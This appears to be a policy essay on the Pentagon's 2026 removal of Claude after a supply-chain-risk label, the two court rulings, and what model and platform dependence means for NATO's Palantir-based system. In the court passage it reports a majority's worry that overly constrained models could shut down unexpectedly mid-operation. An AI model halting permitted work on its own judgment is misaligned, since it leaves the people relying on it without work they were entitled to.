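Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March that it was a supply-chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article on a small news site that quotes the later court opinion at length.

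Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A Marine Corps colonel told Janes on 20 March that the Corps would not use Claude in its part of Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

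The 180 days ran out on 2 September. Eight days later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the talks with Anthropic, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had "transitioned months ago". In early October the Pentagon said that it had stopped using Claude, but the BBC's sources said that the model had still been in Maven only days earlier. Michael and those sources could both be right if most of Maven's work had moved but a few workflows still called Claude. A log of which model answered each request would show whether that was the case.

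Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He was a party to the dispute and gave no error rates, so this is weak evidence that the replacements work better. His claim that the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model is more persuasive, because any supplier can fall behind. The defence company Lockheed Martin told the Associated Press in March that it expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single vendor of language models (O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*).

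### Two courts and two laws

As Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk twice, under different laws. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two courts, and it won in one and lost in the other.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the older law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against contractors. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to take Claude back, because nobody disputed that it could choose its own AI vendor.

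On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that good intentions make no difference. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts, not at a contractor's open enforcement of its terms, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

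The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Washington court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Under the two rulings together, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, including those its contractors supply, but can't punish contractors for doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

Neither ruling is necessarily final. Anthropic asked the full Washington court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* that seventeen former officials supported the request and called the label a pretext, partly because the Pentagon had announced it on social media before preparing any formal justification. Morse (2026) expects a rehearing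 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

Anthropic said that it had no back door or remote kill switch, much as Palantir says of its own software. The majority in the Washington opinion replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This reasoning matters to any military that uses commercial AI. If NATO kept a model on its own servers, the copy would become outdated as the enemy's equipment and rival models changed.

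### Minutes to swap, months to replace

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is "simple to swap out the models". Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that US Maven contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude, and one of them said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software (*Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*). Both accounts are credible, because connecting a new model can take minutes, but changing the software and habits that people developed around the old one takes much longer.

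Suppose an application uses a model to count the vehicles mentioned in a report and shows the number on a map. If the old model returned "40" and the new one returns "about 40 vehicles", the map will show nothing because the application accepts only a number. Somebody will quickly notice the blank map. A change from "possible" to "likely" would be worse, because the application would still work and officers would become more confident for no good reason.

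Users also have to learn the new model's weaknesses. Lauren Kahn, one of the researchers behind the aircraft-identification experiments, told Scientific American that she worried about a slightly higher risk of automation bias early in the transition. Officers who know where Claude goes wrong will keep checking for those mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Users who had built the most customised workflows were the most exposed.

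Retesting is a large but manageable job. If 50 applications have 200 test cases each and a reviewer needs five minutes per case, the review takes 50 × 200 × 5 = 50,000 minutes, or about 833 hours. Ten people working eight-hour days would finish in about ten and a half days. A task force of eight would need 13 days and could do no other work during that time.

That covers only one round of testing with one model. If 15 applications fail and their builders rewrite the prompts, testing those again adds 250 hours. Comparing two candidate models doubles the first round to about 1,667 hours. Software can reduce the work by checking answers that have only one correct form, such as a grid reference. If 60% of the cases are like that, people need to read only the other 40%, which takes about 333 hours. Applications that feed the target list need more than 200 cases, because 200 cases without an error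 support only a claim that the error rate is below 1.5%.

The removal took about seven months, of which reading would account for only a few weeks. Much of the time probably went into security reviews and disconnecting Claude from one piece of software after another. Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. A headquarters that gets a second model approved and tested in advance avoids most of that delay.

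The Pentagon also faced an easy case, because Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help move the work to another supplier and US forces could keep using Claude in the meantime. A headquarters would have no such transition if its supplier went bankrupt or was forbidden by its own government to help.

### What "any AI model" means for NATO

Because MSS NATO supports any AI model, NATO can change models without buying a new platform, make suppliers compete, and run two models in parallel. NATO plans to add more models to those from Mistral AI and Meta, according to the SHAPE statement that the NATO Joint Warfare Centre reposted.

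Before a headquarters can use a model that the platform supports, the model has to run inside the classified network, pass a security review and work with each application. The share of applications that have passed their tests on a second model is therefore a better measure of NATO's ability to replace a model than the number of models the platform can support. If that share is 10%, NATO still depends on the first model for the other 90% of applications.

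Changing the model also leaves most of the platform as it was:

| | New model on the same platform | New platform |
|---|---|---|
| **Data and ontology** | No change | NATO exports everything and maps it to a new structure |
| **Applications** | Builders adjust prompts and retest | Builders rewrite most of them |
| **Access rules** | No change, but testers look for leaks | Administrators rebuild them and each nation checks its own |
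| **Users** | Learn a new set of errors | Learn new errors and a new tool |

Being able to change models therefore reduces NATO's dependence on Mistral AI and Meta but hardly affects its dependence on Palantir. It may even increase that dependence, because each new model makes the platform more useful and harder to leave.

A US order can also affect an ally's choice of model without mentioning the ally. Palantir is a US military contractor, so Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, read literally, would have stopped it from buying Claude for NATO. Amodei said the formal notice applied only to Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence, but that would not have settled whether a supplier could provide Claude to NATO. Lin's ruling removed the broad ban, but it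 came six months after the announcement. NATO's contracts should require suppliers to report at once when such an order might affect a model, even if their lawyers haven't settled what the order means.

Before anyone builds on a model, NATO should also read the model's usage policy and compare it with what the headquarters may need to do in a war. The policy could be too strict for some allies and too loose for others, which is much easier to find out before 50 applications depend on the model.

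### Planning an exit from the platform

Leaving Palantir would be much harder than changing a model, so NATO needs an exit plan that it has tested. Owning the data is not enough, because a usable export also includes the ontology's definitions, the links between objects, the security labels, the provenance and the decision log. Engineers can test the export by loading it into another company's database and comparing 1,000 randomly chosen objects with the originals. If 30 of them have lost a "not for targeting" tag, the export is dangerous even though every object arrived. Nations also have to agree to the transfer, because a nation that released an image to MSS NATO has not necessarily released it to another company's product.

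The connections to other systems need documentation that outsiders can follow. NATO could give an NCIA engineer who has never worked on the platform the documentation for one connected system and ask them to build a working link in a test environment. If the engineer needs Palantir's help, the documentation is incomplete.

NATO also needs the right to keep running the last version while it builds a replacement. Introducing MSS NATO took 21 months, even with the supplier's help and no competitive bidding. The right should therefore last at least two years after the contract ends, and it should include security patches. NATO could also ask Palantir to deposit the source code with a neutral party, which would release it if the company stopped supporting the program. The deposit would be useful only if NATO had people who could build and repair the program.

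NATO could pay a second supplier each year to rebuild three applications from the export, without requiring it to run a complete rival platform. Candidates include the companies in NATO's air command competition and the makers of national systems such as Arcadia. The rebuilds would reveal missing documents and give NATO a basis for estimating how long an exit would take and what it would cost. If each application takes one team six weeks, six teams would need about a year to rebuild 50. NATO would also have to pay for two platforms during the changeover. Poland's contract for Maven costs about $60 million a year, so a year's overlap could cost NATO a similar amount if its price is close to Poland's.

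Some officers will object to spending money on a plan to leave a product they like when the headquarters has urgent work. If Palantir has no competitor, the plan may show that leaving would take years. Knowing that would still help NATO start negotiating a renewal, or looking for a successor, early enough to have a choice. The estimate needs updating every year as staff build more applications.

### The fallback drill

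Headquarters staff have to practise working without the platform, because an exit plan won't help them if the platform fails suddenly. In a fallback drill, exercise controllers switch off the language model, then the whole platform, and finally the network. At each stage, they measure how long the headquarters takes to issue a sound order.

The exercise needs a definition of a "sound" order, or staff will improve their times by sending bad orders quickly. Experienced officers could judge each order without knowing at which stage staff wrote it. They would check that the unit is where the order assumes, that it has enough fuel, that its nation has agreed to the task and that the person who signed the order had the authority to sign it. Exercise controllers know the units' true positions, so they can also check the facts.

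The times and limits in this table are invented:

| What has failed | What staff still have | Time to a sound order | Longest acceptable time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | Everything | 40 minutes | 1 hour |
| **Language model** | Map, search and original reports | 55 minutes | 1 hour |
| **Platform** | Older NATO systems, email and telephone | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| **Network** | Radio, couriers and paper maps | 7 hours | 8 hours |

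This headquarters copes well without the model and barely copes without the network, but it fails badly without the platform. The controllers would have to find out why. The cause might be that half of the staff no longer have accounts on the older intelligence system, or that nobody has entered data into it directly for a year. Both problems are easy to fix, but neither would be noticed while MSS NATO was running.

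A drill can easily overstate how well staff work without the platform. If they know it will go down at nine, somebody will print the map a few minutes before. The controllers should choose the time without telling staff, and sometimes remove the officers who know the older systems best. They should also include partial failures, such as a satellite feed that stops without a warning or a standby model that works but responds slowly, because staff may lose more time deciding whether the platform is still usable than they would if it had failed completely.

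The drill also includes switching the platform back on. While it was off, staff moved units, approved targets and recorded decisions on paper, and none of this is in the ontology. If they trust the map as soon as it returns, they may send a second unit where one has already gone. The controllers should therefore also measure how long the map takes to match the orders staff issued while the platform was off.

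About three years after the platform is introduced, staff turnover will mean that almost nobody at a headquarters remembers working without it. A yearly drill would give most officers at least one chance to practise working without it. The drill would also give NATO a fair way to decide when to retire an older system, which Task Force Maven and the "frozen middle" are otherwise unlikely to agree on. Maintaining old systems, patching their security and training people to use them costs money, and some staff will use them as an excuse to avoid the new one. NATO could retire an old system once the headquarters has met its time limits without that system in two consecutive drills, with different scenarios and staff. Until then, the old system should stay switched on, with current data and people who can use it.
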